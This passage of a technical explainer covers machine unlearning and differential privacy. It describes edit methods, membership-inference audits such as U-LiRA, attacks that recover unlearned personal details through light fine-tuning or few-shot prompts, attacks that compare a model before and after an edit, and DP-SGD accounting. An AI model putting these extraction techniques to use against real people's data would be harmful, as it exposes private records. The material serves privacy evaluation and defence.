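4. The developer takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction.
5. For each weight, the developer divides the size of the deleted data's gradient by the size of the saved gradient. A low ratio suggests that the weight already fits the deleted data closely, and the developer resets the weights with the lowest ratios to fresh starting values.
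6. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining data.

After RELOAD removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, the model's accuracy on them was within 0.3 points of that of a model retrained without them. The gap was about 19 points for both gradient ascent and SCRUB. A method that barely changes the weights had an 18-point gap, so the researchers may have applied gradient ascent and SCRUB too gently. On the 1% task in *TOFU*, RELOAD came close to a retrained model and slightly improved the model's general abilities. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it made the model forget the fictional authors but did not restore its general abilities.

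The saved gradient is itself a privacy risk. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing data from a gradient summed over a whole training set is difficult. But anyone who also holds the remaining data can subtract its gradient from the saved one, and if only one person has asked for deletion, the result is the gradient of that person's record alone.

Ha and colleagues' method, Whiteout, leaves the information in place and overwrites the link between a person and a fact. If someone doesn't want a model to reveal their birthday, the developer fine-tunes the model on about ten invented examples that all give the same false date. The developer needs to know the fact but not which documents contained it. In tests on seven models with at least 3 billion weights, Whiteout reliably stopped the models from giving the real information and had little effect on their other abilities. It doesn't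 meet the definition of unlearning, since nothing would lead a retrained model to favour one false date. It also makes the model state a falsehood about a real person, and Ha and colleagues warn that others could use the technique to plant misinformation.

### Computing cost compared with retraining

Editing saves the most computation over retraining when the model is a language model. To forget 5% of the authors in *TOFU*, Zhang and colleagues' method makes ten passes over 200 questions, or 2,000 training examples. Repeating the fine-tuning without those authors takes five passes over 3,800 questions, or 19,000 examples. Adding one retained question for every forgotten one would double the computation for the edit, to about a fifth of that needed for retraining. If the text to be forgotten came from the original training data, the alternative would be to repeat all of that training, and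 the saving would be far greater. RELOAD took eight minutes on one GPU to edit a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, changing 7% of them.

Editing saves less time for classifiers. Each of SCRUB's passes over the retain set takes about as long as an epoch of ordinary training, so it saves time only because it needs few passes. Fisher forgetting, an older method that estimates how much each weight depends on the data, took longer than retraining in Kurmanji and colleagues' tests and more than twice as long as retraining in Newatia and colleagues' tests.

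These figures exclude the search for a learning rate and a stopping point, which can require running the edit many times. They also exclude checking the result. The best check is to compare the edited model with a retrained one, which requires the retraining the developer was trying to avoid. For a small image classifier that trains in seconds, retraining is simpler and safer.

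## Testing whether an unlearned point still leaks

After the hospital edits its model to unlearn the 34-year-old's record, it needs to check whether an attacker could still tell that the record was in the training set. The attacker has to distinguish a record that the model trained on and then unlearned from one that it never trained on. If the edit is perfect, no attack does better than guessing. But an attack can also fail because it is weak, which makes the edit look better than it is.

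### Why one cut-off for everyone misses leaks

Papers on unlearning have mostly relied on attacks that apply one rule to every example, which *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) calls population attacks. Typically, the tester collects the edited model's losses on forgotten and unseen examples and looks for the rule that best separates the two groups. If the groups overlap almost completely, the attack is right about half the time and the developer reports success.

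Suppose the hospital unlearns 200 patients. On the log(p/(1 − p)) scale that LiRA uses, unseen patients score from −4 for puzzling cases to 8 for routine ones. After the edit, the 34-year-old's record scores −3, which is unremarkable in that range, so a population attack reveals nothing about her. But suppose models that never trained on her record give it scores centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while models that trained on it and then unlearned it give scores centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. A score of −3 is then more than 50 times as likely under the second distribution. The edit pushed her score too low, and an attacker who knows both distributions can be fairly sure the hospital deleted her record.

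### The per-example test

U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from LiRA, estimates those two curves separately for each example.

1. The tester draws many data sets that contain the example and trains a model on each.
2. The tester runs the unlearning algorithm on each of these models, with the example in the forget set.
3. The tester trains another group of models on the same data without the example.
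4. The tester computes the example's LiRA score on every model.
5. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores from the models that unlearned the example and another to the scores from the models that never trained on it.
6. The tester scores the example on the model under test and compares the heights of the two curves at that score. If the "unlearned" curve is higher, the tester concludes that the model once trained on the example.

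If the edit succeeds, the curves coincide and the test gives every forgotten example a 50% probability of having been in the training set. A developer who has already run LiRA to find the vulnerable points can reuse those shadow models and, for each point, only needs to run the edit on the models that were trained on it.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each, they drew 40 forget sets of 200 pictures from a single class and unlearned each set separately, producing 10,240 edited models per algorithm. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets, so that each picture had 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. For comparison, they ran the best population attack they could find and gave it an advantage by fitting it to the target model's own outputs.

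Before any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse, which fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero, each reduced the population attack's accuracy to below 55%, but U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the algorithms in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough for choosing between algorithms, even though it understates how much each one leaks.

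The per-example results were more worrying than the averages, because every algorithm made some of the forgotten pictures easier to identify than before unlearning. These classifiers were heavily overfitted, with a test accuracy of only 73%, so a better-trained model would probably leak less both before and after unlearning.

#### The same test on a language model

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples and 300 invented ones, made up of 100 random strings, 100 private facts such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. The model learned to reproduce all 300. They made 20 models with the invented examples and 20 without, then unlearned one group of 100 at a time with two simple algorithms.

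On the private facts and false answers, U-LiRA was still about 80% accurate or better after ten epochs of unlearning. A population attack on the same models was much less accurate, and anyone relying on it would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. On the random strings, U-LiRA nearly failed after two epochs of one algorithm. By the tenth epoch it was as accurate as before the edit, because the model now gave the strings a much lower probability than a model that had never trained on them would. The estimates are rough because there were only ten shadow models of each kind, but that can't explain such a large gap between the attacks.

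#### Why a single stopping point fails

Models unlearn some examples faster than others, but the usual algorithms stop when the forget set as a whole looks right. By then, some examples still score too high and others already score too low, and U-LiRA can detect both problems.

Hayes and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each example its own stopping point. For each random string, they worked out its probability under models that had never trained on it, and removed it from the unlearning batches once its probability fell below that level. Many strings kept becoming less probable anyway, because unlearning the others made random strings in general less probable. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

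The test's result also depends on chance. Hayes and colleagues took one picture that the test usually identified and produced 100 models that had unlearned it, changing only the order of the training data. The test missed the picture in ten of them. A single test that fails to identify a person's data in one unlearned model is therefore weak evidence that the data no longer leaks.

U-LiRA can make an unlearning algorithm look better than it is if the scores don't follow a bell curve. In an artificial case where the scores had two separate peaks, its accuracy was about 58%, while a version that fitted a flexible curve reached nearly 80%. On a real CIFAR-10 image with lopsided scores, the flexible curve raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. Developers should therefore check the shape of the scores before trusting a low accuracy.

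### The NeurIPS competition

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest comparison of unlearning algorithms so far, a 2023 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that drew 1,121 teams. The organisers trained a network to guess people's age group from photographs of their faces, then asked teams to make it unlearn the data of people who had withdrawn, about 2% of the training data. Each algorithm had to run in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. The teams could not see the photographs or the details of the attacks used to test their algorithms.

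The organisers scored each entry by estimating ε, the quantity in the definition of unlearning, for every forgotten picture. They ran the entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each picture, they tried many cut-offs on the models' scores, and also pairs of cut-offs, to separate the edited models from the retrained ones. Each attempt had a false-positive rate (FPR) and a false-negative rate (FNR), from which they computed

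ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

and kept the largest value for the picture. Suppose the best cut-off wrongly labels 5% of the retrained models as edited and misses 10% of the edited ones. With δ = 0, ε is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If the attack can only guess, ε is 0. Because a stronger attack might separate the models better, the result is a lower bound on the true ε. Every extra 0.5 halved the points that the picture earned. The organisers averaged the points and reduced them if the edited model was less accurate than a retrained one.

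Several of the top entries beat published algorithms, including SCRUB and NegGrad+, even after Triantafillou and colleagues had tuned the published ones on the competition's score. Most top entries first damaged the model, by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score reset the 99% of weights with the smallest values, making it closer to a short retraining run than to an edit. It also received the largest penalty for lost accuracy.

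A few pictures were hard for all the algorithms to forget. Triantafillou and colleagues added up each picture's ε over twelve algorithms, and for these pictures the total came close to the highest possible, about 6 per algorithm. The two algorithms with the best forgetting scores mostly had trouble with different pictures, so combining algorithms might help with some points. Accuracy on the forget set was a poor measure of forgetting, since algorithms that came equally close to a retrained model's accuracy had very different forgetting scores.

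The organisers had considered ranking algorithms by the picture each one handled worst. They decided against it partly because many algorithms were about equally bad in the worst case and so were hard to tell apart. A developer trying to protect vulnerable points cares about the worst case, so the progress the competition measured may not help much.

The winning entries' lead also shrank on other data. With little retuning, only some of them still beat the published algorithms on a set of handwritten characters.

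The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. The most rigorous version of the competition's test needs 20,480 retrained models and as many original ones, and a version that reuses models needs 8,192 of each. A smaller version, which draws 1,024 of each and reuses them throughout, ranked the algorithms in the same order. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a test which takes more computing than retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning. A developer could test an algorithm once and then trust it on later requests, but only with good evidence that it behaves the same way on new forget sets.

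### Testing on the vulnerable points themselves

Hayes and colleagues and the competition both used forget sets made up largely of ordinary examples. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 first, then chose 600 pictures that it identified easily and 600 that it could hardly identify.

U-LiRA compares models that unlearned the 34-year-old's record with models retrained without it. In practice, an attacker has one edited model. Even if her record was never in the training set, the hospital's model has unlearned other people's records, which may have changed its score for hers. The right comparison for measuring leakage is therefore between models that unlearned her record along with others and models that never had it but unlearned the others. Naderloui and colleagues use this comparison, and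 compare with retrained models only to measure how close an algorithm comes to retraining.

The table shows their results for a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures give the share of unlearned pictures that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%; guessing would identify 1%. The forget set for the vulnerable pictures also contained hard-to-identify ones. The last column gives the edited model's accuracy on vulnerable pictures that it was supposed to keep. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set.

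| Algorithm | Random pictures identified | Vulnerable pictures identified | Accuracy on vulnerable pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.9% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% | 70.1% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% | 81.0% |
| GA+ | 7% | 22.8% | 62.5% |
| Retraining | – | – | 96.2% |

Two of the four algorithms expose about a fifth of the vulnerable pictures in the second column, though all four look fairly safe in the first. The figures come from single runs with roughly 200 unlearned pictures each, so small differences mean little, but an average over ten runs gave similar results for SCRUB. U-LiRA identified 1.1% of random pictures from one class and 8.6% of the vulnerable ones, while the new attack identified 1.7% and 11.8%. Most of the increase therefore came from testing the vulnerable pictures, and a developer who already uses U-LiRA would gain most by running it on the pictures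 the audit listed.

With SCRUB and GA+, vulnerable pictures leaked more when the forget set also contained ordinary ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging each training step over a batch that includes ordinary pictures weakens the update the memorised ones need. If so, a developer should unlearn the vulnerable points separately, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that splitting the forget set by degree of memorisation improves unlearning.

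ℓ1-sparse came close to passing. LiRA had selected these pictures because it could identify them, so a rate of 1.9% is a large improvement. But the edited model got more than half of the vulnerable pictures in its retain set wrong, while a retrained model got nearly all of them right. ℓ1-sparse seems to protect the forgotten pictures partly by forgetting unusual pictures in general. If the hospital used it to remove the 34-year-old's record, the model might get worse at diagnosing the other young patient with her disease. It was also easy to tell apart from a retrained model. In the ten-run average, the test that compares the two was right 81% of the time for ℓ1-sparse and 67% for SCRUB.

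ℓ1-sparse leaked more on another network. Naderloui and colleagues took a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, that others had trained on a large data set and fine-tuned it for two epochs on photographs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 6.3% of the vulnerable photographs after ℓ1-sparse and 10.9% after SCRUB. In small language models the leak was larger. After an algorithm based on gradient ascent had unlearned sequences of seven tokens, the attack identified up to 54% of them.

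### Whether suppressed text comes back

Per-example tests are too expensive for large language models, so researchers usually ask the edited model for the deleted text and see whether it answers. This can show that a leak exists, but a model that doesn't answer may still contain the text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, measured the difference on Llama 3.2, an openly available model, in a version with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on news articles and on personal details from the Enron e-mails, applied 19 unlearning methods and tried three attacks:

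- asking directly, for example "Tell me the e-mail address of" a named person
- putting a few examples of such questions with their answers into the prompt
- training the edited model a little further, on 50 examples for three to ten epochs, and asking again

The table shows the share of personal details recovered from the part of the data that the methods targeted. The last column scores the model's answers to questions about the news articles, which it should still be able to answer. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. RMU changes the model's internal representation of the text rather than its outputs.

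| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After light further training | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

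All four methods appear to work when the attacker only asks direct questions. DPO fails once the prompt contains examples, probably because it taught the model to refuse a certain form of question without removing the answer. Gradient ascent and NPO resist that attack, but after light further training the models revealed almost as many details as unedited ones. The retrained model's 13% is the baseline for what further training can produce without any memory of the details. RMU comes closest to that baseline, but the model loses most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

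These comparisons aren't quite even, because Chen and colleagues trained some of the edited models for ten epochs and others for three. The results also depend on how many of the personal details the developer includes in the forget set. When it covered half of them instead of a fifth, recovery after gradient ascent fell to 31%, but recovery after NPO stayed at 57%.

The methods suppressed details that were not on the list about as well as those that were. With gradient ascent and a retain term, for example, further training recovered 53.1% of the listed details and 53.3% of the unlisted ones. Chen and colleagues found that an unlisted detail was more likely to fade if its gradient resembled those of the listed ones (correlation 0.73). Whether the people concerned had exchanged e-mails made no difference. Since all the questions followed one template, the methods may mostly have taught the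 model not to answer questions of that form. That would explain why the forgetting spreads so easily and why a little training reverses it. Consistent with this, the researchers found that most methods had mainly changed the last layers of the network and barely altered the earlier ones.

They found the same weakness on details of fictional authors from *TOFU*. After gradient ascent, the model gave none of the listed birth dates and birthplaces when asked directly. After further training it gave 26% of them, compared with 2% for a retrained model.

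#### Other languages, rounding and repeated attempts

An attacker may be able to recover unlearned facts without changing the model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, translated the *TOFU* questions into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They unlearned the facts in one language and tested the model in the others. They used their own method, UNLEARN, because it was the only one of seven that passed the benchmark's English-language comparison with a retrained model.

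After the researchers unlearned the facts from a Llama 3 model in English, the model passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but did not carry over reliably to the other languages. A failure means that the model differs from a retrained one, which does not by itself prove that someone could extract the facts. The result covers only one method and invented facts. Still, a hospital that tests its letter-writing model only in English can't assume that the result holds for patients who write in another language.

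Compressing a model can also undo an edit. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Chen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which unlearning failed badly after quantisation. This is likely because an edit changes most weights only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. A developer that plans to release the compressed version should therefore test that version.

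Repeated sampling is also worth testing, because a test that takes one fixed answer to each question could miss a great deal. The evidence for this comes from unedited models, from which Borkar and colleagues extracted far more e-mail addresses with random sampling than with greedy decoding.

### Comparing the model before and after

All the attacks so far use only the edited model. Someone who also has access to the original can compare the two, and a better edit makes the deletion easier to see. Suppose the hospital's model gave the 34-year-old's correct diagnosis a probability of 99.8% in March and 73% in April, while its probabilities for other records hardly changed. An insurer who queried the model in both months can conclude that the hospital had her record and deleted it. Exact unlearning by full retraining wouldn't prevent this, because it would produce the same drop.

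Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that sorts examples into three classes: deleted, retained and never in the training set. The attacker can get the full list of probabilities from the model before and after unlearning, and has some data similar to the training set, but doesn't know the model's architecture or the unlearning method. The attacker trains other models on the similar data, makes them unlearn part of it, and trains a classifier on the differences and sums of their probabilities before and after unlearning.

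When the target was an image classifier that used SISA, the sharded method for exact unlearning, the attack correctly labelled 95.6% of examples as retained, deleted or unseen, compared with 33% for guessing. It did about equally well on all three groups. Running an ordinary membership attack on each version separately and combining the answers worked poorly, because it ignores how the two versions are related. Hayes and colleagues had tried a three-way test using only the edited model. It easily recognised retained examples but often confused deleted examples with unseen ones, and access to the old version makes it possible to tell those two groups apart.

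An attacker can compare a model's answers before and after unlearning whenever a company updates a public service, since anyone can save the earlier answers. If the company has published the weights, outsiders can keep the old version indefinitely.

### Harm to the people who stay

Unlearning can also expose people whose records remain in the training set. Hayes and colleagues ran their attack on retained pictures before and after unlearning. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse raised the attack's confidence that a picture was in the training set for over half of the retained pictures, and NegGrad+ raised it for nearly 70%. These figures don't measure the size of the increase, which may often be small. The likely cause is the extra training on the retain set, as with SFTC. The onion effect occurs even with full retraining.

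Fu and colleagues report a rise after full retraining as well. An older membership attack correctly labelled 80.3% of the retained CIFAR-10 examples as members before the deletion and 90.9% afterwards. On three other image collections, the rise was between 6.6 and 11.1 percentage points. These figures include only examples that were in the training set. If the attack also labelled more outsiders as members after the deletion, the rise would mean little.

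Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, show how a person who requests a deletion could learn about other people. The attacker asks the company to delete some data and queries the model before and after, ostensibly to check that the company complied. For any other record, the attacker measures

Δ = (probability of the correct answer after) − (probability before)

After unlearning, the model usually still assigns a high probability to a retained record because it has memorised that record. The probability for a record it never trained on tends to change more, because unlearning removes some of the general patterns used to predict it. Xue and colleagues found this difference when they unlearned 5% of CIFAR-10 from a small network.

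The attacker converts each change Δ into log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), uses shadow models to fit one bell curve for retained records and one for outsiders, and picks the more likely curve for each record. If a retained record goes from 99% to 98%, the converted value is −0.02. If an outsider's record goes from 70% to 55%, it is −0.30. Unlike LiRA, the attack needs only one pair of curves for all records, so it takes little computation, but it will do worse on records that don't behave like the rest. Vulnerable records may be among them, because approximate unlearning made Naderloui and colleagues' models much less accurate on vulnerable pictures that were meant to be retained.

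Fu and colleagues also found that comparing both versions helped their attack recognise retained examples, by up to 22.7% over the best attack on a single version. They tested three defences: returning only the model's answer without any probabilities, training with dropout (which switches off random parts of the network so that it relies less on any single example), and training with differential privacy. All three weakened the attack with some loss of accuracy, and dropout gave the best balance. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy only for the fine-tuning on the retain set, so that unlearning one person doesn't expose another.

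### What an attacker who can only send queries could do

Naderloui and colleagues' attack doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company can't prevent it by keeping them secret. But the attacker needs the exact record, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, data similar to the training set, and knowledge of how the company trained and unlearned. They must also train shadow models, 90 of them in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This is feasible for a small classifier, but most people couldn't do it for a large language model.

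How much the attacker learns depends on what they already suspect. Against SCRUB, the attack detects 11.8% of deleted records at a 1% false-positive rate. If half of the candidate records were deleted, 92% of the attack's flags are correct, but if only 1% were deleted, about one flag in nine is correct. An insurer checking a customer it already suspects of having been a patient is therefore more dangerous than one searching a whole city. The 1% false-positive rate is also loose, at ten times the rate that LiRA studies usually report.

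For language models, an outsider who can only send prompts is limited to the first two of Chen and colleagues' attacks, and gradient ascent and NPO kept recovery below 1% on both. When the prompt contained examples, NPO's recovery rate was below the retrained model's 5%, which suggests overshooting, but an attacker would need a careful comparison to exploit that. Recovery by further training requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, which Chen and colleagues note that several companies offer. A hospital that offers its letter-writing model only through a prompt window could reasonably accept an edit that a developer publishing the weights should reject.

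## How differentially private training limits memorisation

Differentially private training puts a proven limit on memorisation that holds against every possible attack, including ones not yet invented, but it requires the developer to change how the model trains. The popular unlearning algorithms have no proven limit on what they leave behind, so a developer can judge an edited model only by attacking it.

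### The definition

Take a training procedure M that involves some randomness, and two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. By the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

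Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small extra probability δ. The same bound holds with the two training sets swapped, so the record can't make a result much less likely either.

Let S be the set of models that give the 34-year-old's correct diagnosis a probability above 95%, and suppose training without her record produces such a model 5% of the time. With ε = 1, training with her record can produce one at most 14% of the time. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the figure would stay at 5%, but the same guarantee would apply to every record, so the model could learn nothing from any of them. The formula compares training with and without a record, whereas the similar definition of unlearning compares an edited model with a retrained one.

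The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), then a final version with more precise wording (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The draft stresses that differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that someone could make without that person's data. If the hospital's model learns from other patients' records that a certain blood value goes with a certain disease, it may diagnose the 34-year-old correctly from her blood test without breaching the guarantee.

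The draft calls ε ≤ 1 a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, but experiments have found that the larger values do not always protect people in practice. Near and Darais describe the choice of ε as an open research question.

The other number, δ, has to be very small. A procedure that publishes the whole record of one patient picked at random can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n, where n is the number of patients, so with 50,000 patients δ has to be well below 1 in 50,000. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, never fails this completely, because it adds noise at every step. A single DP-SGD run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and a smaller δ goes with a larger ε, so values of ε can be compared only at the same δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*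 (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Let S be all the models for which a membership inference attack answers "in" for a given record. If the record was in the training set, the probability that the model falls in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

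true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

Differentially private training limits the true-positive rate of a membership-inference attack to roughly e^ε times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the limit is about 0.07% with ε = 2 and about 30% with ε = 8. These limits hold regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power.

The same reasoning applies to extraction. Let S be the set of models from which an attacker recovers the 34-year-old's discharge letter, and suppose the attacker would succeed by luck 0.01% of the time with a model not trained on it. With ε = 2, training on the letter raises that to 0.07% at most. The guarantee therefore limits both membership inference and extraction, even though the two attacks succeed on different texts in language models.

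The 30% for ε = 8 overstates the risk from DP-SGD, because it allows for the worst procedure that could satisfy that one pair of ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues show that attacking DP-SGD with typical settings is almost exactly as hard as a much simpler task. The attacker sees one number and has to say whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 1.67. To keep false positives at 0.01%, the attacker has to set the cut-off at 3.72, which is 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the second curve. The attacker therefore recognises numbers from the second curve about 2% of the time.

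| ε (at δ = 10⁻⁵) | μ | Highest true-positive rate under the general formula | Highest true-positive rate for typical DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 30% | 2% |
| 10 | 2.00 | no useful limit | 4% |

The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but the gap is just as wide at higher rates. For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ε = 8, the upper limit on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10% is 99.95% when calculated from the single pair of numbers, and 61% under the more exact calculation. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to report μ, which takes seconds to compute and can be compared across data sets.

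### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples (the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply it rises) and moves the weights the opposite way. DP-SGD combines the examples' gradients differently. Here is one DP-SGD step for a toy model with two weights, using invented numbers. The hospital has 400 records, the clipping limit C is 1, the noise multiplier σ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

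1. Sample a batch. Each record joins with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, so the expected batch size is four. Suppose three routine records and the 34-year-old's join.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. The routine records give (0.3, 0.4), (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.1). The model fits the 34-year-old badly, so her record gives (6, 8).
3. Clip. If a gradient is longer than C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. The routine gradients have lengths of 0.5 or less and stay as they are. Hers has length 10 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
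4. Sum the clipped gradients, which gives (1.0, 1.0).
5. Add Gaussian noise. Draw a random number for each weight from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σC, which is 1 here. If the draws are −0.8 and 1.2, the noisy sum is (0.2, 2.2).
6. Average by dividing by the expected batch size, four, which gives (0.05, 0.55). The actual batch size would itself reveal a little about who was in the batch.
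7. Update the weights by subtracting the learning rate times this average. They change by −0.005 and −0.055.

In ordinary training the sum would have been (6.4, 8.2), and nearly all of it would have come from one patient. Clipping cuts her contribution to a tenth of its size and leaves the routine records' contributions unchanged. Her clipped gradient shifts the sum by one standard deviation of the added noise, so someone who saw the noisy sum would have only weak evidence that she was in the batch. Without clipping, her gradient would have shifted the sum by ten standard deviations, and seeing the noisy sum once would have been enough to tell that she was in the batch.

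DP-SGD affects memorised points most because of how a model memorises them. A routine record soon has a small gradient, because the model has already learned what it needs from similar records. The model can't learn an outlier this way, so the outlier's gradient stays large until repeated updates from that record have made the model fit it. DP-SGD clips each of these updates and adds noise of a similar size. In linear regression, a record's gradient is proportional to its error multiplied by its features, so a badly fitted record with unusual features tends to have a large gradient. Dorseuil and colleagues' formula identifies the same kind of record as leaking most.

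Patterns that many records share survive much better, because the noise in the sum depends on C and σ and does not grow with batch size. If a batch contains 4,000 records whose gradients mostly point the same way, the sum may be hundreds of units long while the noise is about one unit.

### How the privacy loss adds up

A single training step reveals little about any one example, but training takes thousands of steps, and an outlier shifts the model slightly in a similar direction each time it is used. The developer therefore has to work out how much all the steps reveal together.

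Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee. With a sampling probability of 1%, the 34-year-old's record contributes to about one step in a hundred, and an attacker doesn't know which ones. If a step has a small ε for a record that is certainly in the batch, this uncertainty reduces ε to about a hundredth of that value.

The privacy losses from separate steps then combine, which is called composition. The simplest rule adds them up, so ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. This bound is always valid, but it greatly overestimates the loss for long training runs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that it gives ε far above 10,000 for accurate neural networks, while better methods prove values below 10 for the same training.

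The better methods take account of how the noise behaves. For any particular result, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is with the record than without it, which is the same kind of likelihood ratio that LiRA estimates. In some steps the noise happens to make the record look present, and in others absent, so much of the evidence cancels out. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps:

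ε is roughly proportional to q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

where q is the sampling probability and T the number of steps. Four times as many steps double ε, and so does halving the noise.

A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss over training. The first one for DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant, computes limits on certain averages of the privacy loss at each step. It adds these limits over all the steps and converts the total into an ε for the chosen δ. In their example, with σ = 4, q = 1%, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding up each step's ε would give a total well over 100. The best general composition theorem at the time gave 9.34, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. All three figures describe the same training and differ only because of the proof used. Newer accountants compute the whole curve of ε and δ almost exactly. In practice, a developer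 fixes ε and δ in advance and uses the accountant to calculate how much noise the planned number of steps requires.

The proof assumes that each record joins each batch independently. Many implementations instead shuffle the data and split it into batches, because this is faster, so the privacy accountant's figure doesn't strictly apply to the resulting model.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee concerns one record, called the unit of privacy, which the developer defines. It might be a single letter, a fixed-length stretch of text or everything a person contributed. Near and Darais write that this choice often matters more than ε. If the unit is a single taxi trip, for example, the guarantee hides any one trip but not where a passenger lives, since hundreds of trips end at the same address.

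Their test is to write down the two possibilities an attacker wants to tell apart and check whether the corresponding data sets differ by one unit. The insurer wants to know whether the 34-year-old was ever a patient. If the hospital has ten letters about her, the two data sets differ by ten letters, so a guarantee for single letters does not directly limit how well the insurer can tell whether she was a patient.

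Group privacy describes the protection that remains when records are linked. Suppose the training set contains five copies of her letter. Removing each copy changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k linked records changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε), and the guarantee for the group is kε. With ε = 2 for each letter, the guarantee for five copies is ε = 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the formula allows a true-positive rate of 220% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which sets no effective limit. The value of δ also rises, from 0.001% for one letter to about 3.4% for five.

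The bell-curve calculation gives a less pessimistic result but leads to the same conclusion. Five copies shift the second curve five times as far, from μ = 0.5 to μ = 2.5, and raise the highest true-positive rate from 0.06% to about 11%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for text that appears many times, which language models also memorise most readily.

A developer can protect whole people by limiting each person to k records, discarding the rest and adding enough noise to cover all k. Near and Darais recommend the person as the default unit of privacy, although it takes more noise for the same ε. A limit that resets every day or month is weaker, because it hides what someone did in one period but not a habit that lasts across many. Large language models train on web text that rarely identifies its authors, so their developers usually protect smaller units, such as the 1,024-token sequences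 in Google's *VaultGemma* (2025).

### Why no list of vulnerable points is necessary

The definition of differential privacy covers every record, whatever other records are in the dataset, so the hospital doesn't need to know that the 34-year-old is an outlier or train shadow models to find out. Everything else a developer can do after an audit starts with a list of examples, and an example missing from the list gets no protection. Basic DP-SGD gives every record the same limit, although some versions set tighter limits for some records.

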